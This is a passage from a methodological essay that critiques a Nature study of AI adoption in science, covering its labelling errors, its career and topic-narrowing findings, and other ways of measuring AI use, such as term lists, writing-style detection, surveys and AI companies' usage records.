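However, another good explanation is that medical researchers who train a random forest often run a logistic regression on the same data for comparison and name both in the abstract. Shapley additive explanations, a technique for showing which factors drove a model's prediction, also entered the top ten in 2024 and often appears in such papers. Principal component analysis, by contrast, fell from fourth place in 2016–2020 to tenth in 2021–2022 and has not been in the top ten since.

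The lists therefore cannot show how much relabelling took place. A better test would take the papers that name logistic regression but no newer method, and track what share of them mention machine learning each year and what share the model flags. If the two shares rose together, relabelling would be part of the growth. The test could use abstracts from OpenAlex and would not require retraining the model.

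### Papers from AI journals and conferences

Some flagged papers may be ones the team used as positive examples in training. The second round of training had 31,311 positive examples, all from the six disciplines, a number equal to a tenth of the flagged papers. The model would flag nearly all of these examples, since it had trained on most of them.

Hao and colleagues do not mention removing these papers before counting, including in their description of the code. They write that they used the model "to identify all selected papers", which suggests that the papers stayed in. The labelling code would show whether they did.

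Removing all 31,311 would reduce the count to 279,646 and the overall share from 0.75% to 0.68%. There is good reason to remove them, because excluding computer science and mathematics was meant to keep out papers such as an ICML paper with a stray biology tag.

Removing papers published in AI journals and conferences could raise or lower the measured growth. AI conferences have expanded greatly, and ICLR only began in 2013, so removing their papers would lower the recent share. But there were so few AI papers in the early 1980s that a few dozen from *Artificial Intelligence* and the first AAAI conferences could make up much of the starting share. Without them, the growth since 1980 might be larger.

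### Training papers that may predate ChatGPT

The final collection may not contain exactly 31,311 AI-venue papers. The authors gave exactly the same four training counts in their first preprint, although the collection they were sorting then was 64% larger. They evidently did not draw new training papers when they updated the collection.

In the preprint, they also wrote that the training papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, but in the published article they name OpenAlex. Microsoft stopped updating that database at the end of 2021, so if the preprint is right, the model learned from papers written before ChatGPT existed. An older, smaller source would also help explain why the negative examples make up less than 1% of the final collection.

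The model would still be useful for recent papers, because phrases such as "neural network" have kept their meaning and AI researchers were already writing about language models before 2022. Its F1-score for papers from 2023 onward is almost the same as for the deep learning era. But the model might miss abstracts that name a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude and contain no older AI term, in which case the study would underestimate the acceleration after 2022. Searching the collection for these abstracts and counting how many the model flagged would help test this.

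## How labelling errors affect the findings on careers and topics

To compare careers, Hao and colleagues had to classify researchers using the labels on their papers. A single flagged paper makes someone an AI adopter, even if they have published two hundred. Their role in that paper does not matter, so someone who only supplied tissue samples would count. The average AI paper has 5.6 authors, all of whom become adopters.

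A single labelling mistake can misclassify several people. If a tenth of the flagged papers were false alarms, those 31,000 papers would list about 173,000 author names. Some of these people would count as adopters anyway because of their other papers, but many would not.

### More papers, more chances of a flag

The one-paper rule links AI adoption to output even if the labels mean nothing. Suppose a computer flagged 0.75% of all papers at random. The chance that an author with *n* papers has at least one flagged paper would be 1 − 0.9925ⁿ:

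| Papers by one author | Chance of counting as an AI adopter |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 31% |
| 100 | 53% |

If 900 researchers each wrote 5 papers over a ten-year career and another 100 each wrote 50, random flags would label about 33 people in the first group and 31 in the second as adopters. These adopters would average 26.8 papers and everyone else 8.3, so the adopters would appear 3.2 times as productive, compared with 3.02 in the study.

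The match is a coincidence, because the ratio depends on how unequal the researchers' output is. If the prolific ones wrote 20 papers instead of 50, the ratio would be 1.5. But real scientific output is very unequal, so the rule could produce a large gap by itself. It could also produce a gap in citations, since people who publish more collect more citations.

In practice, flagged papers cluster by researcher. A computational biologist may have twenty and a field ecologist none. This clustering weakens the link between how much researchers publish and whether they count as adopters. If AI users put AI in nearly everything they wrote, even those with few papers would count as adopters, and nobody else would. The bias is strongest for people with a single flagged paper among many ordinary ones. Hao and colleagues do not report how many adopters are in this position.

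Missed papers add to the bias. If the model finds 60% of AI papers, a researcher who wrote one has a 60% chance of counting as an adopter, while a researcher who wrote five has a 99% chance. Researchers who wrote few AI papers are therefore more likely to end up in the comparison group by mistake than those who wrote many.

The team could test how much of the gap comes from the rule without new data or labels. They could shuffle the flags at random among papers from the same discipline and year, work out who would then count as an adopter, and recalculate the ratio. If adopters identified from the shuffled flags had 2.5 times the output of others, most of the published gap would come from the rule rather than from AI.

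Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison among researchers who had published every year for at least five years, and adopters produced 2.40 times as many papers a year as non-adopters. Among those with at least ten consecutive years of publications, adopters produced 2.41 times as many. This check excludes people who published briefly and left, but it does not remove the link between output and flags, because output still varies a lot among those who stay.

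### Time to project leadership

The study treats scientists as junior until they first appear as last author, when it counts them as leaders. It fits a curve to the time this takes, assuming that junior scientists have the same chance of becoming leaders every year. The average wait is 1/λ + 1 years, where λ is the fitted yearly rate. The rate is 0.158 for AI adopters and 0.130 for others, which gives the reported averages of 7.33 and 8.70 years.

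Prolific scientists are likely to become last authors early whether or not they use AI. Suppose every paper has a 5% chance of making a junior scientist a last author. Someone who publishes two papers a year waits ten years on average, and someone who publishes four waits five. Over a twenty-year career, random flags would label 26% of the slower publishers and 45% of the faster ones as AI adopters. Labelled adopters would then become leaders sooner on average, even if AI had no effect on their careers.

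Hao and colleagues sort scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, but do not say that the paper had to come before the first leadership role. If it did not have to, a neural network paper from 2018 could count towards explaining why someone became a leader in 2005. Counting only papers from the junior years would create the opposite bias, because people who stay junior for longer have more time to publish an AI paper, and adopters would look slower to become leaders than they are. A fairer method would treat each scientist as a non-adopter until their first AI paper and as an adopter afterwards.

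The finding about leaving academia is open to the same objection. Junior scientists who adopt AI have a 45% chance of becoming established, 13.64% higher than the chance for others, which is therefore about 40%. But someone who quits after three papers has few papers that could be flagged. If papers were flagged at random, 2% of such people would count as adopters, compared with 20% of those who stay long enough to write thirty papers. The statistical evidence is also weaker here than elsewhere in the study. In four of the six disciplines, the study reports P values below 0.2, while the usual standard is 0.05.

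### The matched comparison

Hao and colleagues recognize that successful scientists may be more likely to take up AI, so they compared scientists whose careers had started in similar ways. They matched 11,019 scientists who published their first AI paper in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never adopted AI but had similar annual citation counts in their first three years. By year ten, the adopters were receiving 24.45% more citations a year. When the groups were matched on early output instead of citations, the adopters were publishing 9.61% more papers. The pattern was the same for another 9,837 scientists who adopted AI in year five.

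These differences are far smaller than the headline ones. The table converts all of them to percentages.

| AI adopters compared with | Papers per year | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|
| All other researchers | 202% more | 384% more |
| Others, five or more consecutive years of publishing | 140% more | 288% more |
| Others, ten or more consecutive years of publishing | 141% more | 331% more |
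| Matched researchers, in year ten | 9.61% more | 24.45% more |

The last row covers a single career year and only people who adopted AI early, so it is not quite comparable with the other rows. Even so, the gap in output shrinks to about a twentieth of its original size when the two groups start out alike. This makes the last row the best starting point for estimating what AI might do for a career.

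Press reports have tended to use the unmatched comparison, which compares adopters with all other researchers. Brown (2026) writes in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that adopters published roughly three times as many articles and received nearly five times as many citations as "comparable peers", but those figures come from the unmatched comparison.

Matching does not rule out several other explanations. Hao and colleagues describe matching on citations or output, but do not mention discipline, country, institution or the year a career began. A doctoral student who joins a large, well-funded laboratory may get both access to AI and a long list of coauthored papers. Researchers without a flagged paper also vastly outnumber those with one, yet the team matched 11,019 adopters with only 1,926 non-adopters, and the article does not explain why.

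The comparison group includes only scientists who *never* adopted AI, which creates another bias because every later paper is another chance to be flagged. Suppose that after the matching period, half of the scientists in each group write 10 papers each and the other half write 40. The adopters average 25 papers. Random flags would remove 7% of the less productive scientists from the comparison group and 26% of the more productive ones, leaving an average of 23.3. The adopters would then average 7% more papers even if AI had no effect, not far from the 9.61% in the study.

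This example assumes a wide spread in later output, and a narrower spread would produce a smaller bias. The citation gap is harder to explain this way. Some of it may come from the AI papers themselves, which receive 98.7% more citations a year than other papers and may still be cited in year ten.

Economists have criticized a similar rule in research on chatbots. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), by Kusumegi and colleagues, dates an author's adoption from the first manuscript with statistical signs of chatbot writing, and reports a large rise in output afterwards. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet replied in *PNAS* that this rule produces an apparent rise even if chatbots have no effect. According to their abstract, months with many papers are more likely to contain a detected one. The months before adoption contain none by definition, so they tend to be months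 with fewer papers.

This criticism applies less to the *Nature* comparison because both groups had similar records up to and including the year of the adopters' first AI paper. But the comparison also uses published papers both to identify who adopted AI and to measure what adoption achieved. An independent record of adoption would avoid this problem.

The evidence supports Hao and colleagues' caveat about causation better than it supports their conclusion from the matched comparison that "AI itself contributes to the observed advantages".

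### Measuring the range of topics

For the finding about topics, the label stays with the paper. The team used the language model SPECTER 2.0 to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, with papers on related subjects close together. The study's measure of breadth, *knowledge extent*, is the distance from the center of a group of papers to the one farthest away:

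center: c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper *i*, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. In each discipline, the team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, calculated the knowledge extent of each group, and repeated this 1,000 times. The samples had to be equal in size because a larger group is more likely to include a very distant paper. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The team used a sample of 10,000 papers only to draw a picture of the map, but Physics World mistakenly attributes the result to that sample.

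The article calls knowledge extent a "diameter", although a distance from the center is a radius. More importantly, knowledge extent measures distance, not the number of topics, so a 4.63% decrease does not mean that scientists study 4.63% fewer topics.

Knowledge extent also depends heavily on one paper per sample, the one farthest from the sample's center. If four papers are at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (6, 2) on a flat map, their center is (2, 1), and the last paper is the farthest from it, which gives a knowledge extent of 4.1. Without that paper, the knowledge extent of the other three is 1.5.

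This makes faulty records a concern. A cookie notice stored in place of an abstract probably lies far from any real science, and the classifier is unlikely to flag it as AI. Such records would make the non-AI group more spread out without affecting the AI group. If only one non-AI paper in 200 had such text, 99% of the samples of 1,000 would include at least one. Papers with the wrong subject tag, such as a history essay that OpenAlex filed under medicine, could have the same effect.

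Hao and colleagues also calculated each group's entropy, a measure of how evenly its papers are spread over the map. Entropy was lower for AI papers in every discipline. A single stray paper has little effect on it, so outliers are unlikely to explain the whole finding.

### Why similar wording could look like narrowing

A more serious objection is that the classifier and the map both use a paper's title and abstract. Papers chosen for their similar wording will tend to lie closer together on a map built from wording, even if they cover very different topics.

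Two abstracts might begin "We trained a convolutional neural network to detect tumors in liver scans" and "We trained a convolutional neural network to detect craters on Mars". The sentences are nearly the same, though their subjects are unrelated. If one team had used biopsies and the other had counted craters by eye, their abstracts would share much less. SPECTER's training may add to the effect, because it used citations as a sign that papers are related, and AI papers from distant fields often cite the same work on methods.

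A small amount of shared wording about methods might be enough to produce the study's entire contraction. Suppose that differences in subject contribute 90 of every 100 units of squared distance from the center among ordinary papers, and differences in method contribute the other 10. Suppose also that AI papers are just as varied in subject, but their methods are so alike that method contributes only 1 unit. Their squared distance is then 91, and their distance, which is the square root of this, is 4.6% shorter than that of ordinary papers. That equals the contraction the study found, without any narrowing in what scientists investigate. The example is only a rough guide because it uses typical distances, while knowledge extent uses the largest one.

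Hao and colleagues draw conclusions about which questions scientists neglect, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena. Similar methods are not evidence that scientists neglect these questions, though one could argue that a shared method is also a kind of narrowing, since science loses something if everyone analyzes data in the same way.

Labelling errors could distort the comparison in either direction. Ordinary papers wrongly labelled as AI probably make the AI group look broader. Missing AI papers make it look narrower, because they tend to mention AI only briefly and their wording is least like that of other AI papers. They hardly affect the non-AI group, since even if the model missed half of all AI papers, a sample of 1,000 from that group would contain only seven or eight.

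### What the authors' checks rule out

Hao and colleagues checked the contraction in two main ways. They divided the disciplines into more than 200 subfields and found a contraction in over 70% of them. They also sorted topics into ten tiers by each of several factors, including earlier citations, funding and data availability, and found a contraction within every tier.

These results answer a different objection, that AI papers look narrow only because scientists use AI in a few suitable areas. If that were the whole explanation, the contraction should mostly disappear in comparisons within one area. But AI papers within a subfield still share their vocabulary, so the wording effect would remain in both checks. The subfield result also means that in up to 30% of subfields, AI papers covered at least as broad a range of topics as other papers. This fits poorly with a narrowing caused by AI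 itself, although small samples could account for some of the exceptions.

The results also hold when the team changes how it measures distance. One check uses cosine distance, which compares directions instead of positions, and another uses 135 coordinates instead of 768. In both checks, the positions still come from the same titles and abstracts.

The team's preferred explanation is that AI draws scientists to topics with plenty of data, but the evidence for this also depends on wording. The team estimated how much data a topic has from how often its titles and abstracts contain words such as "data" and "dataset". This measure rises with the share of AI papers in a topic, and the correlation grew from 0.24 in the machine learning era to 0.43 in the generative AI era. AI papers use these words often, so part of the correlation may come from their wording rather than from the amount of data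 available. Counting the words only in papers that don't use AI would reduce this problem, and the team did use only such papers to measure how influential a topic already was.

### The missing comparison with another method

The most direct test of the wording objection would be to apply the same procedure to a method unrelated to AI. The team could train a classifier on journals devoted to mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and use it to flag papers across the six disciplines. Doctors use mass spectrometry to test blood and geologists use it to date rocks, so the flagged papers would cover many subjects. If their knowledge extent were also about 5% smaller than that of other papers, the AI result would reflect the selection of papers by vocabulary more than the use of AI. If not, the case for a real narrowing would be much stronger.

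Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology, which they identified by the word "nano" in titles, to find out whether other new technologies attract citations in the same way. Nanotechnology papers eventually fell back to the citation levels of other papers, while AI papers stayed ahead. The team compared only citations, but they could have calculated the nanotechnology papers' knowledge extent with little extra work because they already had the papers and their positions on the map.

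Another test would be to remove the method from each abstract before placing it on the map. A language model could rewrite "We trained a convolutional neural network to detect tumors in liver scans" as "We detected tumors in liver scans", and remove mentions of biopsies and other methods from the non-AI abstracts. Any remaining contraction would be a better estimate of how much the range of subjects had narrowed.

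### Engagement between follow-on papers

The wording objection applies less to the 22% drop in follow-on engagement, because engagement is measured from citations. If *n* papers cite the same original work, they could cite each other at most n(n − 1)/2 times, and engagement is the percentage of these possible citations that exist. Labelling errors affect this measure only when the original paper is mislabelled.

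Engagement tends to fall as the number of citing papers rises. Suppose each citing paper cites, on average, one of the others. With 10 citing papers, 10 of the 45 possible citations between them are made, so engagement is 22%. With 20, it is 20 out of 190, or 11%. AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers, so they could have lower engagement simply because they are cited more. The article compares engagement by discipline but does not mention comparing papers with equal numbers of citations.

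Hao and colleagues found that the knowledge extent of an AI paper and the papers citing it is 3.46% larger than for other papers. A new method for training neural networks may attract citations from cardiologists and geologists, who have little reason to cite each other. Low engagement among citing papers may therefore reflect how widely a method has spread, rather than what Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds" around popular topics. The flagged papers probably include many on AI methods, which would strengthen this effect.

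As evidence of overlapping research, the Evans study reports that the closest pairs of papers that cite the same work but not each other are 76.51% closer than the closest pairs that do cite each other. This comparison does not separate AI papers from others. It also includes about ten times as many pairs that do not cite each other (539 million) as pairs that do (52 million), and the larger group is more likely to contain an extremely close pair by chance. If OpenAlex contains duplicate records of a paper, they would look like perfect overlap.

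### Replications that reuse the labels

Hao and colleagues repeated their analyses on the Web of Science subset and on the papers from the generative AI era. The results were consistent with the main ones, but the recent period was too short to study career transitions.

The Web of Science replication suggests that obscure journals are not driving the findings, and the replication on recent papers makes it less likely that the findings apply only to older kinds of AI. But both use the labels from the main analysis, so neither tests the effect of labelling errors. A climate paper that the model wrongly flagged for the word "deep" is still an AI paper in the Web of Science replication, and its authors are still adopters. The one-paper rule and the map of topics are also the same. To test the effect of the labels, someone would have to sort the papers again by another method and repeat the comparisons.

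### Changes since the first preprint

The preprint went through four versions. The findings changed considerably from the first version, in December 2024, to the published article, although the classifier was probably the same throughout.

| | First preprint | *Nature* article |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sorted | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Annual papers, adopters compared with others | 1.67 times as many | 3.02 times as many |
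| Earlier project leadership | About 4 years, in biology, medicine and physics | 1.37 years overall |
| Junior scientists per team, AI and other papers | 1.47 and 2.31 | 1.99 and 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team, AI and other papers | 3.48 and 4.14 | 3.58 and 4.01 |
| Subfields with a contraction in topics | More than 70% | More than 70% |

The advantage in output tripled, from 67% more papers to 202% more, while the head start in leadership fell by about two thirds. The article does not discuss either change. The smaller collection may be one reason, and the team may also have changed how it selected researchers or identified them in the database. Whatever the cause, the size of the career effects depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with AI. The direction of the findings and the result for subfields were more stable.

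The first preprint's supplementary figures do not include the matched comparison, the tiers of topics, the nanotechnology comparison or the separate analysis of the generative AI era. The authors evidently added these later, perhaps in response to reviewers. *Nature* names Giovanni Colavizza, Luis Nunes Amaral and Catherine Shea as three of the reviewers. The additions address who adopts AI and where they use it, but do not change the labels.

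### Outside comment

Most outside commenters have accepted the labels and discussed what the findings mean. Zhao quotes Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale University, who said the results should set off "loud alarm bells" about a tool that "benefits individuals but destroys science". Yian Yin of Cornell University praised the scale of the analysis, and added that the variety of AI tools and uses makes such patterns extremely hard to quantify. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, accepted that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, but would rather build large datasets in the fields that lack them than have scientists move away from data-heavy methods.

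Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, accepts the headline figures without question and puts much of the blame on how universities and funders reward scientists. Researchers under pressure to publish choose safe projects, and AI helps them complete more of them. This argument does not depend on the threefold figure and would still apply if AI raised output by only a tenth, though the incentive to adopt AI would be much weaker.

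Economists have more directly questioned the link between AI and the narrowing of research topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites the *Nature* results but points to research settings in which AI has directed attention toward less explored areas. It also describes theoretical work by Gans, in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to fill gaps in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental work, and only highly capable AI encourages them to explore. If Gans is right, a study dominated by papers from before 2023 may be a poor guide to how later systems will affect research.

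The novelty results from Ding and colleagues also seem to be evidence against narrowing. Across all modes, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of cited journals, and 5 points more likely to introduce new terms. These results do not contradict the *Nature* study, because hundreds of teams may be making the same unusual combination at once.

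## Other ways to measure AI use in science

Estimates of AI use in science range from under 1% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers measure different things. Hao and colleagues looked for AI in titles and abstracts. Others have searched for terms from a list, trained classifiers on different examples, looked for writing patterns typical of chatbots, studied AI companies' records, surveyed scientists, or compared papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Some of these methods detect uses of AI that the *Nature* classifier cannot.

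### Term lists and subject tags

The oldest method is to list AI terms and count the papers that contain them. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* (Lu et al., 2024) mentions a study of AI in China that searched only for "artificial intelligence". In 2019, the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, searched for about 60 phrases in every subject and about 35 only in mathematics, computer science and engineering. Limiting a phrase to technical fields avoids some false matches, but it also misses papers in other fields, such as chemistry, that use the phrase in its technical sense.

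Ambiguous search terms are hard to avoid. A widely used 2021 list by Liu, Shapira and Yue includes "learning model", which matches papers on machine learning but could also match a study of how nursing students learn.

Two well-known studies relied less on hand-picked terms. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), Frank and colleagues used the subject tags in Microsoft Academic Graph, the database that OpenAlex replaced. Gao and Wang (2024) took typical phrases from AI papers and looked for them in papers from other fields. They found, as Hao and colleagues later did, that AI was spreading across the disciplines and that papers using it received more citations.

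CSET measured how well lists of terms and subject tags identify AI papers. On arXiv papers whose subject labels editors had reviewed, CSET's own list of 104 English terms found 62% of the AI papers, and 79% of the papers it selected were about AI. The list also missed half of the papers from top AI conferences, partly because technical abstracts often use obscure terms. Microsoft's subject tags did slightly worse and missed 56% of the conference papers.

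With a term list, anyone can check why a paper was counted. A list also works well for a narrow question, such as how many abstracts mention AlphaFold. For AI use as a whole, a trend may reflect updates to the list as well as changes in science.

### Classifiers trained on other labels

CSET also trained a classifier using arXiv's subject labels. Authors choose one or more labels for each paper, and volunteer editors correct them. CSET treated six labels as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, robotics, multiagent systems, and computation and language. Papers with none of these labels served as negative examples.

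Unlike the *Nature* study's venue labels, arXiv's subject labels describe individual papers, so a physics paper that uses a neural network can carry a machine learning label as well as a physics one. But arXiv has little medical research, and an author who uses AI only as a tool may not add an AI label. CSET's classifier, which was trained on arXiv's labels, is therefore also likely to be best at finding papers mainly about AI.

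Lu et al. first gathered candidate papers from Web of Science with a broad search that included 196 keywords selected from papers on artificial intelligence. They then labelled 4,000 articles by hand and trained several models on them. One used the articles' subject categories, another processed their text with SciBERT, and a third matched keywords. A final model combined the results.

The table shows how these methods performed in their developers' own tests. The F1-scores for the term list and the ensemble are calculated here from the published precision and recall.

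| Method | Test papers | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's term list | arXiv papers | 79% | 62% | 0.69 |
| CSET's classifier | arXiv papers kept out of training | 89% | 87% | 0.88 |
| Lu et al.'s ensemble | 4,000 hand-labelled articles | 92% | 97% | 0.94 |

Lu et al. report that their ensemble scored 0.15 higher on F1 than an existing set of search terms. Both comparisons suggest that trained classifiers are substantially better than term lists.

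The scores do not show which classifier is best, because the tests differ in difficulty. The arXiv test is hard because mathematicians and physicists share much of their vocabulary with AI researchers. The ensemble sorts only the papers that the initial search retrieved, so if the 4,000 test articles came from that search, the 97% does not account for any AI papers the search missed. The ensemble's precision would also probably be lower on a collection like the *Nature* study's, where AI papers are much rarer.

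Methods that find similar numbers of papers may not find the same papers. CSET applied its term list and classifier to 72.6 million publications in all fields from 2010 onward. The term list selected 2.5 million and the classifier 2.7 million, but only about 1.4 million papers were selected by both. CSET also tested Microsoft's tags and a method based on clusters of papers that cite each other. Together, the four methods selected 5 million different papers, but only 595,000 were selected by all four.

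The choice of method can also change a study's conclusions. Among papers with a known institution, 44% of those selected by the term list had an author in China, compared with 38% for the classifier and 35% for the citation clusters. Researchers could use CSET's classifier to label the *Nature* study's papers a second time and check whether its findings change.

### Language models and full texts

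A language model could read whole papers and answer a question about each one, such as whether the authors used a machine-learning method in their analysis. This would find AI use mentioned only in the methods section. The gain could be large, judging by Castro-Torres and colleagues' comparison of abstracts with full texts.

Access to papers is now a bigger obstacle than cost, because many articles are behind paywalls and open-access papers may not be typical. Having a language model read all 41.3 million papers, at 8,000 tokens each, would take about 330 billion tokens, but a random sample would be enough to estimate how common AI use is. A sample of 10,000 papers from one year would take 80 million tokens, and an estimate of 7% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point from sampling.

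The model would also make mistakes, so people would need to check some of its answers. For example, it might count a paper as using AI when the paper only cites earlier AI research. Even a model that made no mistakes would miss AI use that the authors never mention.

### Traces of chatbot writing

A paper's style can sometimes reveal AI use that the paper doesn't mention, because chatbots use certain words unusually often. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak and colleagues counted words in more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They used the years before ChatGPT to predict how often each word would appear in 2024, and found that some words, such as "delves", were far more common than predicted.

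The size of the excess gives a minimum for chatbot use. Suppose earlier trends predict that 10% of abstracts will contain at least one word from a chosen group, but 22% do. Chatbots then probably affected at least 12% of abstracts. The true share is likely higher, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. Kobak and colleagues estimated that chatbots had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

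Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead compared human and chatbot versions of the same texts. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and measured how the words changed. An invented example shows how this can be used. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of the original abstracts and 11% of the rewritten ones. If 3% of new abstracts contain the word, about a fifth of them probably came from a chatbot:

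0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%

This works much better for a large group of papers than for a single one. In the example, 27% of the abstracts that contain "pivotal" have no chatbot text, and 89% of the chatbot abstracts do not contain the word. A detector for individual papers therefore has to combine evidence from many words, and it still makes mistakes.

Kusumegi and colleagues needed labels for individual papers because they wanted to follow authors over time. They applied their detector to about 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from the social science repository SSRN and 221,000 from the biology repository bioRxiv. After authors posted their first paper with signs of chatbot writing, their output rose 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors. Some of this rise may come from how the team dated adoption, as economists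 have objected.

The increase was larger for authors who probably had more to gain from help with English. It ranged from 43.0% to 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 23.7% to 46.2% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This supports the idea that chatbots save time on writing, though names are a crude guide to a person's first language.

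The citation results differ from the *Nature* study's. Authors who had adopted chatbots were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and they cited newer and slightly less famous work. Both findings can be true, since an author can draw on a wider range of sources while studying a more popular topic. The studies also cover different groups, because Kusumegi and colleagues looked for scientists who write with chatbots, while Hao and colleagues looked mainly for scientists whose abstracts discuss AI methods.

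*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) measures style in full texts, using the discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints. The share with at least one em-dash, the long dash that chatbots often use, rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% afterwards. But an em-dash is poor evidence of AI use in any one paper. At the old rate, about 1,580 of the later preprints would have contained one, more than a third of the 4,322 that did.

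All these methods miss chatbot text that an author has thoroughly rewritten, and they provide little information about chatbot use for writing code or searching the literature. Kusumegi and colleagues add that their detector cannot identify which coauthor used the chatbot. The signs of chatbot text also change over time because newer models write differently from GPT-3.5, authors delete well-known chatbot words, and some people pick up chatbot phrases from their reading.

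### Surveys

Researchers can survey scientists directly about whether they use AI. A survey can cover uses that leave no trace in a paper, but the result depends on who answers and how the question is worded.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, reports that nearly half of more than 600 scientists use some form of AI every day. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* gives the full breakdown for the 637 people surveyed: 46.6% use AI intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. The survey's figure for AI use could therefore be 47%, counting only intensive users, or 93%, counting everyone who uses it at least sometimes.

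With 637 participants, the 46.6% figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points from random variation alone. Recruitment may be a larger source of error, because Google found participants through online panels, whose members may use AI more than other scientists do.

*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) cites a survey of 2,430 researchers by the publisher Wiley, which put AI adoption at 84% in 2025. This may be consistent with Google's lower figure for daily use, since many people who have adopted AI do not use it every day.

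Surveys are less reliable for measuring productivity. The scientists in Google's survey estimated that AI saves them almost 7 hours a week on average, but people rarely know how long a task would have taken without it. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

Some of the other answers give some independent support to the *Nature* study's finding that topics narrowed, because they do not depend on the wording of abstracts. Scientists reported a shift toward safer questions, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. However, these are only the impressions of people who may be unusually keen on AI.

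### Usage records from AI companies

AI companies have records of what people ask their models to do. In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of scientists based on such records. All three sell AI tools to researchers and benefit if people think these tools are useful and widely used. Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the conversations are private.

The Google team started with about 15 million interactions with its Gemini models. One classifier removed personal and educational conversations. The team then kept only the occupations in which research is common, and used another classifier to separate science from other work. They found that scientists account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. Any mistake in identifying scientists affects this result, just as labelling mistakes affect the *Nature* study.

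Google's study also covers more than 2,600 specialized models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather. Scientists in its survey used these models about as much as they used coding assistants. Chatbot records alone would miss these models, which are the kind of AI the *Nature* classifier is most likely to find. Google also has an interest in the results, since its DeepMind laboratory created AlphaFold.

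Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists for OpenAI. The scientists were enrolled in a program, announced by OpenAI in July 2026 for 100,000 researchers, that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. People who sign up for free AI tools are likely to be interested in AI, so the study can show how such scientists use ChatGPT but not what share of all scientists use it. Its comparison of seven fields also leaves out medicine, the largest discipline in the *Nature* study.

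Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up 27%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology site 智东西. These are the uses an abstract is least likely to mention. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, quotes Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, who sees a huge gap between how much scientists use AI for writing and how often they acknowledge it. He said that most journals allow such help if authors declare it, but that few authors do.

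OpenAI sorted the messages automatically, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories. This protected the scientists' privacy, but it meant that nobody could check the categories against the messages.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the sessions took place in August and September 2026 on consumer plans, so the sample leaves out scientists who use Claude only through a university or company subscription. It includes sessions in both the chatbot and Claude Code, a programming tool.

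Anthropic used one classifier to decide whether a session was scientific research and another to assign it to a field and a task. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, reports a test of the second classifier on 5,000 artificial conversations with known answers. The classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69%. Real conversations may be harder to classify, since people often change the subject or leave out context.

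The table compares what scientists did in these sessions with Anthropic's estimates of how they divide their research time.

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

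Scientists used Claude heavily for writing and analysis, and much less for gathering data, which often requires physical work. Computer scientists, who are 4.3% of the world's researchers, accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. These figures do not measure the share of scientists who use Claude, because one person can have hundreds of sessions.

OpenAI's figure for research ideas counts people, while the Claude figure counts sessions, so the two are not directly comparable. Liao and colleagues found that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, compared with 4.2% of Claude sessions. OpenAI included anyone who sent at least three messages about ideas. The average participant sent about 320 messages, so someone could be among the 68% while using less than 1% of their messages for ideas.

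Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and in August 2026 it opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions instead of those of outside researchers. Anthropic has let three outside groups design studies of its data, though it ran the data collection for them. A more useful study for measuring AI use in science would link scientists' usage records, with their consent, to their publications, providing the independent record of adoption that both the *Nature* study and Kusumegi and colleagues lacked.

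### Comparing papers before and after ChatGPT
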